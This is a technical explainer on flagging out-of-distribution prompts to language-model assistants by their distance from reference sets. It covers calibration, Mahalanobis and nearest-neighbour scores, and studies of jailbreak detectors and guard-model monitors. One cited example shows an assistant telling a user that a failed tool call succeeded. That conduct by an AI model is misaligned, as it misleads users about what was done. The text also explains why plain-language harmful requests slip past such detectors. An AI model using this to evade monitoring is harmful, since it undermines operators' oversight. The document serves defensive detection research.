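# Detecting out-of-distribution prompts by their distance from a reference distribution

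## What it means to ask whether a prompt is in distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a new piece of data comes from the same source as data already collected. A distribution describes which inputs occur and how often. For a language model, the new piece of data is a prompt, the text that a user sends, and the existing data is a collection of prompts that the model's operator knows to be acceptable. A detector measures how far the new prompt is from that collection and flags it if it is too far. The operator decides what to do with a flagged prompt, and may refuse it or pass it to a person.

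The method suits assistants with a narrow job. For example, a shop might run an assistant for orders and returns, where customers ask where a parcel is or whether they can exchange a pair of boots. The underlying model can also write poems and explain tax law, which the shop doesn't want it to do. Instructing the model to stay on topic helps only partly. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave models written policies for 21 single-purpose assistants, then asked them exam questions on unrelated subjects. Three large open models of the time failed to refuse about 12% of these questions on average, ranging from under 1% for Qwen-3 235B to 30% for Llama-3.3 70B. A separate detector in front of the model does not depend on the model following its instructions.

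The question is much harder to pose for a general-purpose assistant. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) points out that "off-topic" means little when the system prompt invites users to chat about anything.

### From prompt to decision

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant, "My boots came in the wrong size, can I swap them?" A neural network called an embedding model converts the message into a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers. (The vector can also come from inside the language model itself.) This vector is the prompt's representation, and texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that lie close together. The detector compares it with the vectors of the reference set, the shop's stored examples of acceptable prompts, and computes a single distance score, which is higher when the prompt is farther from the set. If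 the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the detector flags the message. Otherwise, the message goes to the assistant.

The trusted region consists of all prompts that score at or below the threshold. "Trusted" means only that the detector lets the prompt pass. One can picture the region as a cloud around the reference vectors, though its actual shape depends on how the detector computes distance. Its boundary also depends on the operator's choices, such as the embedding model and the threshold.

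In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) formalize this pipeline for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. The prompt is x, the reference data is R, and the score is s(x; R). The operator collects a second set of acceptable prompts, the calibration set C, and chooses a false-alarm budget α, the share of acceptable prompts that the detector may flag. The threshold τ is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores in C, so a share α of those scores exceed it. The detector flags x when s(x; R) > τ. With α at 1% and a thousand calibration prompts, about ten of them score above τ. Changing C affects only τ, but changing R affects the score of every prompt, including the calibration scores that determine τ.

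A third collection, the test set, is used to measure two kinds of error. A false alarm is an acceptable prompt that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate (also called the false positive rate, or FPR) is the share of acceptable prompts it flags. A miss is a prompt that the detector should have flagged but did not. The detection rate (also called the true positive rate, TPR, or recall) is one minus the miss rate. The test set therefore needs both acceptable prompts and prompts that should be flagged, while the reference and calibration sets contain only acceptable ones. Readers should check which class a paper calls "positive", because practice differs, as Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, where they report their results both ways. If the acceptable class is the positive one, the "false positive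 rate" is the miss rate as defined here.

No prompt should sit in more than one of the three sets:

- **Reference and calibration.** A calibration prompt that also belongs to the reference set may be its own nearest neighbour, so its distance comes out too small, the threshold lands too low, and new prompts set off more false alarms than the budget allows.
- **Calibration and test.** The operator placed the threshold so that a share α of the calibration prompts would exceed it, so measuring the false-alarm rate on those same prompts just returns α.
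- **Reference and test.** A test prompt that the detector has already stored looks closer than a new one would, and false alarms seem rarer than they are.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, meet the first requirement by using half of their clean data to learn the score and the other half to calibrate it. The scores of new acceptable points then follow the same distribution as the calibration scores, so the calibration quantile applies to them too. Tehabsim and colleagues drew calibration prompts from a public collection that had also supplied part of one detector's reference data, so to meet the requirement they had to remove the prompts that were already in that reference data.

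### Different and harmful are separate questions

People judge these detectors by whether they catch prompts from a different distribution than the reference prompts or by whether they catch harmful prompts, often without saying which. A prompt can meet one criterion and not the other, as two messages to the shop show. "Write a Python script that sorts a list of names" is harmless but has nothing to do with orders. "My parcel came yesterday, but I want to say it never did and keep the refund. How should I word it?" asks for help with fraud, but in the vocabulary of honest refund claims. A distance score will probably flag the first message and pass the second.

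Chua and colleagues have almost the same first case, a healthcare policy chatbot that a user asks for Python code, and they separate such requests from jailbreaks. Lei and colleagues also treat answering a forbidden but harmless query as a separate kind of failure, a loss of control by the business that runs the assistant. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) instead put adversarial prompts, toxic content and off-topic queries in one out-of-distribution class, because they argue that an attack must depart from ordinary language to exploit a model's weaknesses. That is plausible for attacks that append strings of odd characters, but it does not cover the refund message, which is entirely in plain English.

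Some invented figures show how much the choice matters. Of 1,000 messages to the shop, 900 are honest questions about orders and returns, 60 are harmless but off-topic, and 40 ask for help with refund fraud. The detector flags 9 of the honest questions, 57 of the off-topic messages and 4 of the requests for help with fraud.

| What the detector ought to flag | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
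| Off-topic messages (60) | 95% | 1.4% |
| Harmful messages (40) | 10% | 6.9% |
| Everything but honest messages about orders and returns (100) | 61% | 1.0% |

The detector flags the same prompts in all three rows. "95% detection" and "10%" are both correct figures for it, but neither is useful unless the person reporting it states the question. The third row is included because the first question can be interpreted in more than one way. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for image classifiers, adopts a definition in which the application determines the distribution. Fraudulent refund claims are therefore in distribution if the shop counts all its ordinary traffic about orders and returns, but slightly outside it if the shop counts only honest traffic.

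Distance is only a proxy, even for the first question. A customer's request to return a harpsichord bought with a late uncle's gift card is an acceptable message from a sparse region of the reference distribution, and it may well get a high distance score. Inputs from outside the distribution can also get low scores. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The classifier had never needed the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so it represented them similarly. A distance score based on its features ranked a random dog as farther out than a random familiar image only about 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A text embedding model learns from far more varied data and should detect large differences better, but a distance score still cannot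 detect a difference that the representation leaves out.

### Near and far

OpenOOD distinguishes near-OOD data, which differ from the reference data only in meaning, from far-OOD data, which also differ visibly in style or domain. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) apply this distinction to text to test whether a request is within an assistant's scope. Their near cases come from the same dataset as the in-scope examples but belong to other classes. For the far cases, they treat newsgroup posts as in scope and take the out-of-scope examples from other datasets, including film reviews.

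*OpenAutoNLU* (2026) gives a finer scale with four steps, which can be applied to the shop's assistant. "Can you resole the boots I bought last year?" is close, because it is a neighbouring request that the assistant does not handle. "Are you hiring?" is one step further. The Python script is far, and a string of random letters is very far.

Near-OOD prompts are much harder to detect than far-OOD ones. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) reports that language models of every size tested detected far-OOD text almost perfectly without extra training, but only the largest, at 65 billion parameters, performed satisfactorily on near-OOD text. Podolskiy and colleagues tested their detector on a dataset with a category for sending a text message, and it wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message" as in distribution. People also find near cases hard to classify. Some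 of the detector's apparent errors were labelling mistakes by the dataset's makers, who had marked a request for today's weather forecast as out of scope although weather was one of the categories.

The detection rate on a mix of out-of-distribution prompts therefore depends heavily on what is in the mix. Almost any detector will score well if the test set contains enough gibberish, but the shop's problems are more likely to come from out-of-distribution requests that resemble its usual ones.

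### One prompt or a whole batch

The detector in the shop has to classify each message as it arrives. Two-sample tests instead compare two whole collections to see whether they come from the same distribution. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tried these tests on image data in batches of 10 to 10,000, and they state explicitly that their method cannot decide whether any given sample is in or out of distribution.

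Testing a batch and testing a single prompt can give opposite answers. In January the share of messages about returns might go from a fifth to a half. A batch test would detect the change, even though every message is of a kind the shop sees all year. One request for a Python script among ten thousand order queries, on the other hand, would not noticeably change the batch. Ganguly and colleagues call the per-sample question the harder one. It is harder because a per-sample test has only one prompt to work with and cannot combine faint signs from many, as a batch test can. Batch tests are still useful for monitoring a detector, though Rabanser and colleagues warn that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the shifts are often benign.

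### Approved lists and block lists

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to prevent bad behaviour by filtering. An approved list restricts the assistant to a narrow range of queries, while a block list rejects known types of bad behaviour. Measuring a prompt's distance from a reference set of acceptable prompts is a kind of approved list that uses examples instead of written rules. A safety classifier, which learns from labelled examples to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones, is the learned counterpart of a block list.

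One reason to model acceptable prompts is that, as Chua and colleagues hold, nobody can list every unsafe or off-topic prompt by hand. Ganguly and colleagues add that the defender has to keep extending such a list, while an attacker needs only one new form of prompt. A detector built without harmful examples is at least not tied to known attacks. But it does not measure harm, so it will stop the Python request as readily as a real attack and may not stop the refund fraud. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own distance detector, which could pick out departures from helpful requests in general, including harmful ones, but did clearly worse at detecting harmful requests in particular.

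Many working systems combine an approved list with a block list. For example, MTK, one of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues examined, compares each prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious examples. From here on, "reference set" means a set of acceptable prompts unless otherwise stated.

### A short history

In 1936 P. C. Mahalanobis introduced a distance between a point and a distribution that accounts for how widely the data spread in each direction. In the 1990s engineers who wanted to recognise failing helicopter gearboxes had few failures to learn from, so they trained models on healthy gearboxes alone. This approach has been called one-class classification since 1996. The term "OOD detection" emerged only in 2017, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which found that OOD detection and related fields, such as anomaly and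 novelty detection, had developed in isolation from one another. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied Mahalanobis's distance to the internal features of image classifiers. In one comparison its method caught 90.9% of out-of-distribution images and the best earlier method caught 45.6%, with both accepting 95% of in-distribution images. Podolskiy and colleagues applied the technique to text in 2021, for dialogue systems that must recognise requests they cannot handle, and in 2022 Bai and colleagues tried a variant on prompts to a general assistant. By 2025 and 2026 researchers had turned to prompt safety. Ganguly and colleagues compare each prompt with about 40,000 safe examples, using three embedding models together. In November 2026 Tehabsim and colleagues tested how well detectors that read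 a model's internal signals stay within their false-alarm limits on real users' messages.

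## Choosing the reference prompts and the representation

Every distance score measures how far a prompt is from some collection of text, and the operator decides what that collection represents. It may represent a model's training data, the requests a service covers, or prompts that people have vetted as safe. The same prompt can be close to one collection and far from another. For example, when someone asks the shop's assistant for a Python script that sorts a list of names, the request is ordinary relative to the underlying model's training data and probably close to something in a collection of safe prompts to general assistants, but it is far from the shop's own traffic.

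### What the reference set stands for

A model's training data are a suitable reference for a detector that should show when the model is handling unfamiliar inputs. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses the training data of a guard model (a safety classifier). In one of its examples, the training conversations include calls to an outside tool that always succeed, and these conversations are labelled "safe". At test time a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model classifies the conversation as safe, but the distance score is high because failed calls did not appear in the training data.

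A low score against this kind of reference set is evidence that the model's training covered such input, but not that the model learned to handle it well or that the input is benign. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses both the safe and unsafe halves of a guard model's training set as reference data and scores a prompt by its distance to the nearer class, so a familiar attack counts as in distribution. That makes sense if the guard model already catches familiar attacks, but not if the distance score is the only defence.

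Training data are an awkward reference for a general language model because pretraining covers so much text that little lies outside it. Feng and colleagues accept that some of their test cases are not new relative to pretraining. They instead measure distance from the data used in the later, smaller stages of training, because they believe models acquire most of their safety behaviour there. An operator who rents a model from another company usually can't access the pretraining data or the data from these later stages.

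A reference set can also represent the service's intended use. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an e-commerce assistant for order tracking and returns, which should reject or reroute a request for medical advice before generating an answer. With this kind of reference set, a low score is evidence that the service covers the request. The score doesn't measure whether the model will answer correctly or, as the refund-fraud message showed, whether the customer is honest. A new service has a written policy but no traffic, so staff or a language model has to make up the first reference prompts, which may not resemble what customers write.

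The third option is a vetted collection of safe prompts, such as the one Ganguly and colleagues assembled from public instruction datasets. A low score is then evidence that a prompt resembles known safe use. Of the three options, only this one relates the score to safety, but the detector still measures only resemblance, and a low score doesn't show whether the service covers the request.

### What goes into the set

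A representation captures more about a prompt than its subject, so the reference set has to cover all the ways acceptable prompts vary. Otherwise, the detector can flag acceptable prompts because of their wording, as Li and colleagues found. They treated 38 kinds of request from bank customers as in scope and 39 other kinds as out of scope. They also produced 500 test messages by having a language model paraphrase in-scope requests without changing the customer's intent. With the threshold set for about 5% false alarms, a Mahalanobis score flagged practically all the paraphrases but only 18% of the out-of-scope requests. The wording affected the score far more than the request did. Messages that customers tidy up with an AI tool would presumably be flagged too, unless the reference set contains similar messages.

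Length has a similar effect. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out that reviews average 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) in one film-review dataset and 19 in another, so length alone largely separates the two. If the shop's reference prompts are all one-line questions, a prompt containing a whole email exchange may look like an outlier. Formatting matters too, including in sets of malicious examples. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew new sets of benign and malicious reference prompts for a detector, its detection rate on one fixed family of attacks ranged from 0 to 100%, and they examined formatting quirks in the malicious examples as a possible cause.

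A detector can appear to work across languages when it doesn't. Ganguly and colleagues report nearly constant performance on harmful prompts in 14 languages, which they attribute to a signature of harm that is the same in every language. They measure performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. One version of their detector scored about 0.98 in every language. But their appendix describes up to 800 harmful prompts per language and a single pool of safe prompts, rather than a separate safe set for each language. If that pool has little Japanese in it, a detector that flagged everything in Japanese would score just as well. Ruling this out requires harmless prompts in the same language. Feng and colleagues include such a set, 500 safe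 conversations machine-translated into Swahili, only to count false alarms.

A random sample can miss rare but legitimate uses. If a use makes up a share p of traffic, a random sample of n prompts contains no example of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a use that accounts for one message in 2,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a 61% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of including at least one example requires about 3/p prompts, or 6,000. Listing the rare uses and adding examples by hand takes less effort. Those additions belong only in the reference set, because the calibration set has to keep the proportions of real traffic.

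Bad prompts in the reference set make other bad prompts look normal. Ganguly and colleagues tested their detector on hh-rlhf, a public dataset from Bai and colleagues in which people had chosen the better of two replies. They used the chosen replies as the reference and the rejected ones as outliers. Every method they tried scored close to 0.5. They blame the reference data, since the "safe" replies included lists of profanities. With properly curated prompts, their detector reached 0.98 on an attack that rewrites harmful demands as a student's innocent-looking questions. Contamination is probably only part of the explanation, because the two replies in a pair sometimes differed by a single word, and cleaning the data would not put much distance between them.

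The operator should keep duplicates that reflect real traffic, such as "Where is my order?" sent by many customers, and remove those that arise because two public datasets share a source. The removal should happen before the operator divides the data, or the same text will end up in both the reference and the calibration sets. Leftover copies can also mislead detectors that measure the distance to, for example, the fifth-nearest reference prompt, because five copies of one odd message are enough to make the region around it look well populated.

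### How many prompts are enough

Good average performance requires few reference prompts. Ganguly and colleagues found that AUROC levelled off at around 0.90 with 1,000 safe prompts, and that 500 were enough to do well on most of their benchmarks. This is weak evidence about performance on rare uses, because they hardly affect an average.

The minimum number of reference prompts also depends on the distance measure. Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of a covariance matrix, which records how each pair of dimensions varies together. With n prompts the matrix has rank at most n − 1, so a representation of 1,024 numbers needs at least 1,025 prompts for the inverse to exist, unless the operator simplifies or adjusts the matrix. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* illustrates the problem using banking requests and a model fine-tuned on the same few examples that served as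 the reference. With one example per class, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and with ten it scored 0.94. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of vectors, scored 0.91 with one example per class and 0.97 with ten.

### An embedding model or the language model itself

A separate embedding model works with any assistant, including one whose internals the operator cannot access, and its vectors stay the same when the assistant changes. The main drawbacks are having to run a second model and depending on what its makers trained it to represent. To reduce this dependence, Ganguly and colleagues combine three embedding models. They say performance stayed strong when they swapped in others, but they call this a heuristic observation and give no figures.

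The alternative is to use activations, the vectors that the assistant's own model computes while it processes the prompt. They add little computing time. In Li and colleagues' timings, adding a Mahalanobis score raised the time for a forward pass from 9.6 to 10.0 milliseconds. Activations may also reflect distinctions that this model uses and that a general embedding would obscure. But the operator needs access to the weights, and any change to the model, even storing the same weights less precisely, changes the vectors. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.991 to 0.955 on an easy test. An operator who updates or compresses the model should therefore recompute the reference vectors and calibrate again.

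### Which layer, and which token

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces one vector per token. Information about a prompt's topic or purpose may be clearer in earlier layers than in the final one, whose vectors mainly serve to predict the next token. Bai and colleagues got their best results from the middle layers of their large models. Li and colleagues searched all layers and kept the one that best separated in-scope prompts from a development set of outliers. Across three sizes of one model family, the best layer for a given kind of boundary was at roughly the same relative depth, so a new size may not need a search from scratch. Because this search fits the detector to examples of what it should catch, the final test should use outliers from a different source.

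The operator also has to reduce many token vectors to one. The usual argument for using the last token's vector is that it is the only one that can reflect the whole prompt, because in most current language models each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. However, the last vector may depend heavily on how the prompt ends, or on the formatting that the chat software adds after it.

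Averaging over all tokens, as *AdaptiveGuard* does, is less sensitive to a prompt's ending than using only the last token, but it can hide a few strange tokens in a long prompt. Ten in a prompt of 1,000 contribute only 1% of the average. *AP-OOD* (2026) objects more generally that an average discards the arrangement of the token vectors. Suppose one prompt has token vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and another has (0, 1) and (0, −1). They share no vectors, but both average to (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can distinguish them. Real prompts are unlikely to cancel out exactly, but any information lost in averaging can't be recovered from the average. Computing both representations takes little compute, so an operator can compare them on the near-OOD prompts that concern the operator.

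### Generic or fine-tuned

Until 2023, researchers commonly fine-tuned a model on the in-distribution task before measuring distances. Uppaal, Hu and Li argued in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) that this makes outliers harder to detect. A pretrained model places all text from one domain in a single cluster, well away from other domains. Training it to classify that text splits the cluster into one per class, with gaps between them. The fine-tuned model then represents an outlier in terms of those classes, which places it in a gap, close to in-distribution text on every side.

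Chen and colleagues found a related mechanism when they tested, at successive points in fine-tuning, whether a simple classifier could still tell from a sentence's vector how long the sentence was and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The classifier got worse at both as training went on, and detection of text from another source also got worse, even though accuracy on the main task rose. Such features are useless for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, but they help identify text from another source.

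The results are more mixed than the claim suggests. The table gives the share of outliers that a Mahalanobis score misses when it accepts 95% of in-distribution text.

| Test | Pretrained model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Uppaal and colleagues: a different dataset (newsgroup posts against sentences from an inference test) | 0% | 25% |
| Uppaal and colleagues: unseen categories of news | 94% | 47% |
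| Chen and colleagues: a change of style or source, average | 30% | 81% |
| Chen and colleagues: unseen classes, average | 71% | 34% |
| *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*: different datasets | 0% | 0.4% |
| *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*: unseen kinds of banking request | 57% | 23% |

Fine-tuning improved detection in every near-OOD case here (the rows with unseen categories, classes or kinds of request). It made detection of far-OOD cases much worse in the first two studies, which used small models of about 100 million parameters, but hardly worse in the third, which fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write out the name of the class. When the researchers in the third study instead attached a separate classifier to the model, as the earlier studies had, detection got worse again. So the warning applies mainly when fine-tuning trains a classifier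 and the outliers differ in style or source.

Ganguly and colleagues cite the warning as a reason to use generic embedding models. These models are also fine-tuned, but to capture general similarity of meaning rather than to sort text into a fixed list of classes. An operator who expects both kinds of outlier can combine scores from a pretrained and a fine-tuned version of the same model. Chen and colleagues cut the average miss rate on their benchmarks this way by about 8 percentage points compared with the best earlier method.

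### Helpful prompts as the reference: an experiment from 2022

Bai and colleagues made most of these choices in an early test on prompts to a general assistant. They used two sets of conversations between crowdworkers and language models. In the helpfulness set, workers asked for help with any text-based task, such as editing a document or discussing a plan. In the harmlessness set, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery. The researchers used the helpfulness prompts as the reference and fitted the detector without any harmful prompts.

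For each prompt, the researchers took a vector of activations from one layer of a model. They computed the mean and covariance of the vectors from the helpfulness prompts, then scored unseen helpful and harmful prompts with the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. They repeated this for every layer of models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Detection worked better with larger models, and the best AUROC, about 0.85, came from the middle layers of the largest, which has 64 layers.

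An AUROC of 0.85 means that in 15% of random pairings, the helpful prompt scored as farther from the reference distribution than the harmful one. It is also unclear how much of the separation was due to harm. The workers wrote the two sets under different instructions, so the prompts probably differed in tone and subject as well, and a distance score can pick up any of these differences.

The researchers next gave the detector a few harmful examples, a technique called outlier exposure. They left the language model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its activations, with all the helpful training prompts in one class and ten harmful prompts in the other. They duplicated the ten harmful prompts until the classes were the same size. They then used the classifier's output for the harmful class in place of the distance score. AUROC for the largest model rose to 0.94, with a standard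 deviation of 0.02 over five random draws of the ten prompts. The smallest model, with 13 million parameters, reached 0.86 with ten examples, about the same as a model 4,000 times its size without any.

### What ten known outliers do to the promise

Bai and colleagues recommended the distance score because it did not depend on the particular harmful content they had. Using the ten harmful examples brings that dependence back. An ordinary Mahalanobis distance grows as a prompt moves away from the reference mean in any direction, but a linear classifier's score grows only in the direction that best separates the helpful prompts from these ten. A new kind of harm that differs from helpful prompts in some other direction can therefore get a score typical of helpful prompts.

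The ten examples and the harmful test prompts came from the same dataset, so this weakness cannot show up in the jump from 0.85 to 0.94. The jump shows that a little supervision greatly improves the detection of harms like those already collected, which is useful but is also what a safety classifier does.

Li and colleagues ran a harder test, with newsgroup posts as the in-scope text. They trained a linear score using short questions as the known outliers, then tested it on sentence pairs from another dataset. Its AUROC averaged 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.19 between runs. A Mahalanobis score from the same layer reached 0.84, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. But at a threshold set for about 5% false alarms, the linear score detected 40% of the outliers and the Mahalanobis score detected none. Training on known outliers can therefore help detect unfamiliar ones, but how much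 it helps seems to depend on luck in the choice of examples.

An operator with a handful of harmful examples should probably use them to compute a second score alongside the distance score. The test then has to include whole categories of harm that the examples do not cover. Feng and colleagues followed this principle in their benchmark by keeping seven types of failure out of the training data. They also had a language model check samples of the training data for examples of these failures. It usually flagged under 1% of conversations, and most of those flags were false positives.

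### Documenting a reference set

Published descriptions can be hard to reconstruct even when they are detailed. The main text of Ganguly and colleagues names three sources for the reference prompts, and the appendix names four. The fourth is hh-rlhf, the dataset whose "safe" examples the same paper criticises for toxic content. A record that lets someone else rebuild and judge a reference set would cover the following:

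- What the set stands for (training data, the service's scope or vetted safe use), and what a low score therefore entitles the operator to claim.
- Each source, with its version, its collection dates and the number of prompts taken from it. If different tests use different reference sets, list them separately.
- Who screened the prompts, under what policy, and how many bad ones a second reader found in a random sample.
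- Counts by language, length, format and type of request, with the rare uses that staff added by hand and the legitimate uses known to be missing.
- The rule for removing duplicates and near-duplicates, and whether it ran before the split into reference, calibration and test sets.
- The exact representation: model and version, numerical precision, layer, choice of token or average, any text that the software adds around the prompt, and the length beyond which it cuts a prompt off.
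- Every outlier that anyone used during development, including those that only helped to choose a layer or a setting.
- A dated log of later changes, such as harmless prompts added after false alarms, with the threshold recalculated each time.

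## Computing the distance

A detector needs a single number for how far a prompt is from the reference set. Several formulas can produce one, and which of two prompts counts as farther away can depend on the formula. In the formulas below, x is the vector that represents the new prompt, d is the number of values in that vector, n is the number of reference prompts, and μ is the mean of their vectors.

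### Distance to the mean

The simplest score is the Euclidean distance ‖x − μ‖ from the mean μ to the prompt x. The detector stores only μ and needs about d multiplications per prompt. This distance weights every direction equally, but reference prompts rarely spread equally far in every direction. If the shop's messages vary greatly in length but little in subject, an ordinary long complaint about a late parcel may lie farther from the mean than a short question about tax law.

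Cosine distance, 1 − x·μ / (‖x‖‖μ‖), depends only on the angle between x and μ and takes about as much compute as Euclidean distance. Many embedding models produce vectors of length 1, and for these the two distances rank prompts identically, because ‖x − μ‖² = 1 + ‖μ‖² − 2x·μ and only the last term differs between prompts. Activations vary in length, so the two distances can rank them differently.

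Cosine distance works badly when all the vectors share a large component. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, although their second coordinates have opposite signs. Subtracting their mean, (100, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1. This correction helps a detector that compares prompts with individual reference prompts, but not one that compares them with the mean, because the mean becomes the zero vector, which has no direction.

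### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance corrects for unequal spread. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, which is the average of (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ over the reference vectors xᵢ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each dimension, and the other entries record how pairs of dimensions vary together. The squared distance is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Suppose the representation has two dimensions, the mean is (0, 0), the variances are 4 and 0.25, and the dimensions are uncorrelated. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. The diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹ are 1/4 = 0.25 and 1/0.25 = 4, so D² is 2² × 0.25 = 1 for the first point and 2² × 4 = 16 for the second. Taking square roots gives Mahalanobis distances of 1 and 4. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is ordinary, and the second is four, which is rare. Most papers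 on OOD detection skip the square root. This doesn't change the ranking, so the detector flags the same prompts as long as the operator calibrates the threshold with the same version of the distance.

The distance also accounts for correlation. Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.9, so the two dimensions tend to rise and fall together. Neither (1, 1) nor (1, −1) is unusual in either dimension alone, but D² is 1.05 for (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1), because the second point is high in one dimension and low in the other.

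Podolskiy and colleagues write D² in an equivalent form that shows the effect of inverting the covariance matrix. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular axes along which the reference vectors are uncorrelated. If yᵢ is the position of x − μ along axis i and λᵢ is the variance along that axis, then D² is the sum of yᵢ²/λᵢ over all d axes. A small departure along an axis where the reference prompts hardly vary can therefore add more to D² than a large one along an axis where they vary a lot.

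The implied assumption is that the reference vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, a single cloud that thins out evenly from its centre. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo et al., 2022) points out that the negative logarithm of a Gaussian's density is D²/2 plus a constant, so ranking prompts by distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under that Gaussian. An operator can compute the distance for data of any shape, but if the data aren't Gaussian, a low score may not mean that reference prompts are nearby.

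### When the reference prompts form clusters

Suppose the shop's reference set has eight prompts. Four are about orders, at (−6, 0), (−4, 0), (−5, 1) and (−5, −1), and four are about returns, at (4, 0), (6, 0), (5, 1) and (5, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), where there are no prompts. The variances are 25.5 and 0.5, with no correlation. A new prompt at (0, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, while one at (5, 0), the center of the returns cluster, has a distance of √(25/25.5) ≈ 0.99. Any threshold that accepts the prompt at (5, 0) therefore also accepts the one at (0, 0).

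One remedy is to give each class of prompts its own mean μ_c and take the distance to the nearest:

D²(x) = min over c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c).

Here Σ is the average of (xᵢ − μ_c)(xᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ, with each reference vector measured from the mean of its own class. Lee and colleagues introduced this version for image classifiers. It needs class labels, which the shop could take from its list of request types or get from a clustering algorithm. It also assumes that every class is Gaussian with the same covariance. Estimating one matrix from all the classes helps when some have little data, but a class that is broader than the others will produce more false alarms.

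Another remedy is to drop the Gaussian and measure the distance to the k-th nearest reference prompt:

r_k(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖,

where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest reference vector. With k = 1, the trusted region is the union of balls around the individual reference prompts, so it can take any shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, first scale every vector to length 1, and they found that the method performed poorly on an ordinary image classifier without suitable preparation of this kind. They also ran a statistical test for normality on their image vectors, and it rejected the Gaussian assumption for each class.

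| Score | Prompt at (0, 0), where there are no reference prompts | Prompt at (5, 0), in the middle of the returns cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, one mean | 0 | 0.99 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one mean per cluster | 7.07 | 0 |
| Distance to the 2nd nearest reference prompt | 4 | 1 |
| Distance to the 5th nearest reference prompt | 5.10 | 9 |

The last row shows how the nearest-neighbour score fails. The returns cluster has only four prompts, so the fifth nearest neighbour of an ordinary returns message is a message about orders. If a legitimate use has fewer than k examples in the reference set, the detector will tend to flag it. But if k is very small, one stray or bad reference prompt is enough to make nearby prompts look acceptable. Sun and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 5,000 and settled on 50 for a dataset with 5,000 training images per class and 200 for one with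 500 per class. An operator who has added ten examples of each rare use by hand should keep k well below ten.

However, a single mean can work well even when the reference data contains many classes. Podolskiy and colleagues found little difference between one mean and 150 class means on a dataset with 150 kinds of request, and the single mean held up better when they reduced the amount of reference data. The means of 150 classes can differ from one another in at most 149 directions, and the vectors had several hundred dimensions. Out-of-scope requests probably stood out in the remaining directions, where acceptable requests barely varied. A single Gaussian fails only if an outlier falls between the clusters and also looks ordinary in every other direction.

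### Subtracting a second distance

Much of what makes a prompt lie far from the reference set has nothing to do with scope. A message with odd punctuation, for example, is far from the shop's messages and also far from most other text. Relative Mahalanobis distance tries to cancel such features by subtracting the distance to a second, background Gaussian:

RMD(x) = D²(x; μ, Σ) − D²(x; μ₀, Σ₀).

In the original version for classifiers, the first term is the distance to the nearest class mean, and the background Gaussian is fitted to all the classes together. Ren and colleagues adapted this to models that summarise or translate text, which have no classes. They fitted the first Gaussian to text from the model's training domain and the background Gaussian to a broad collection of web pages. A negative score means a text is closer to the domain than to the background, after allowing for how widely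 each spreads.

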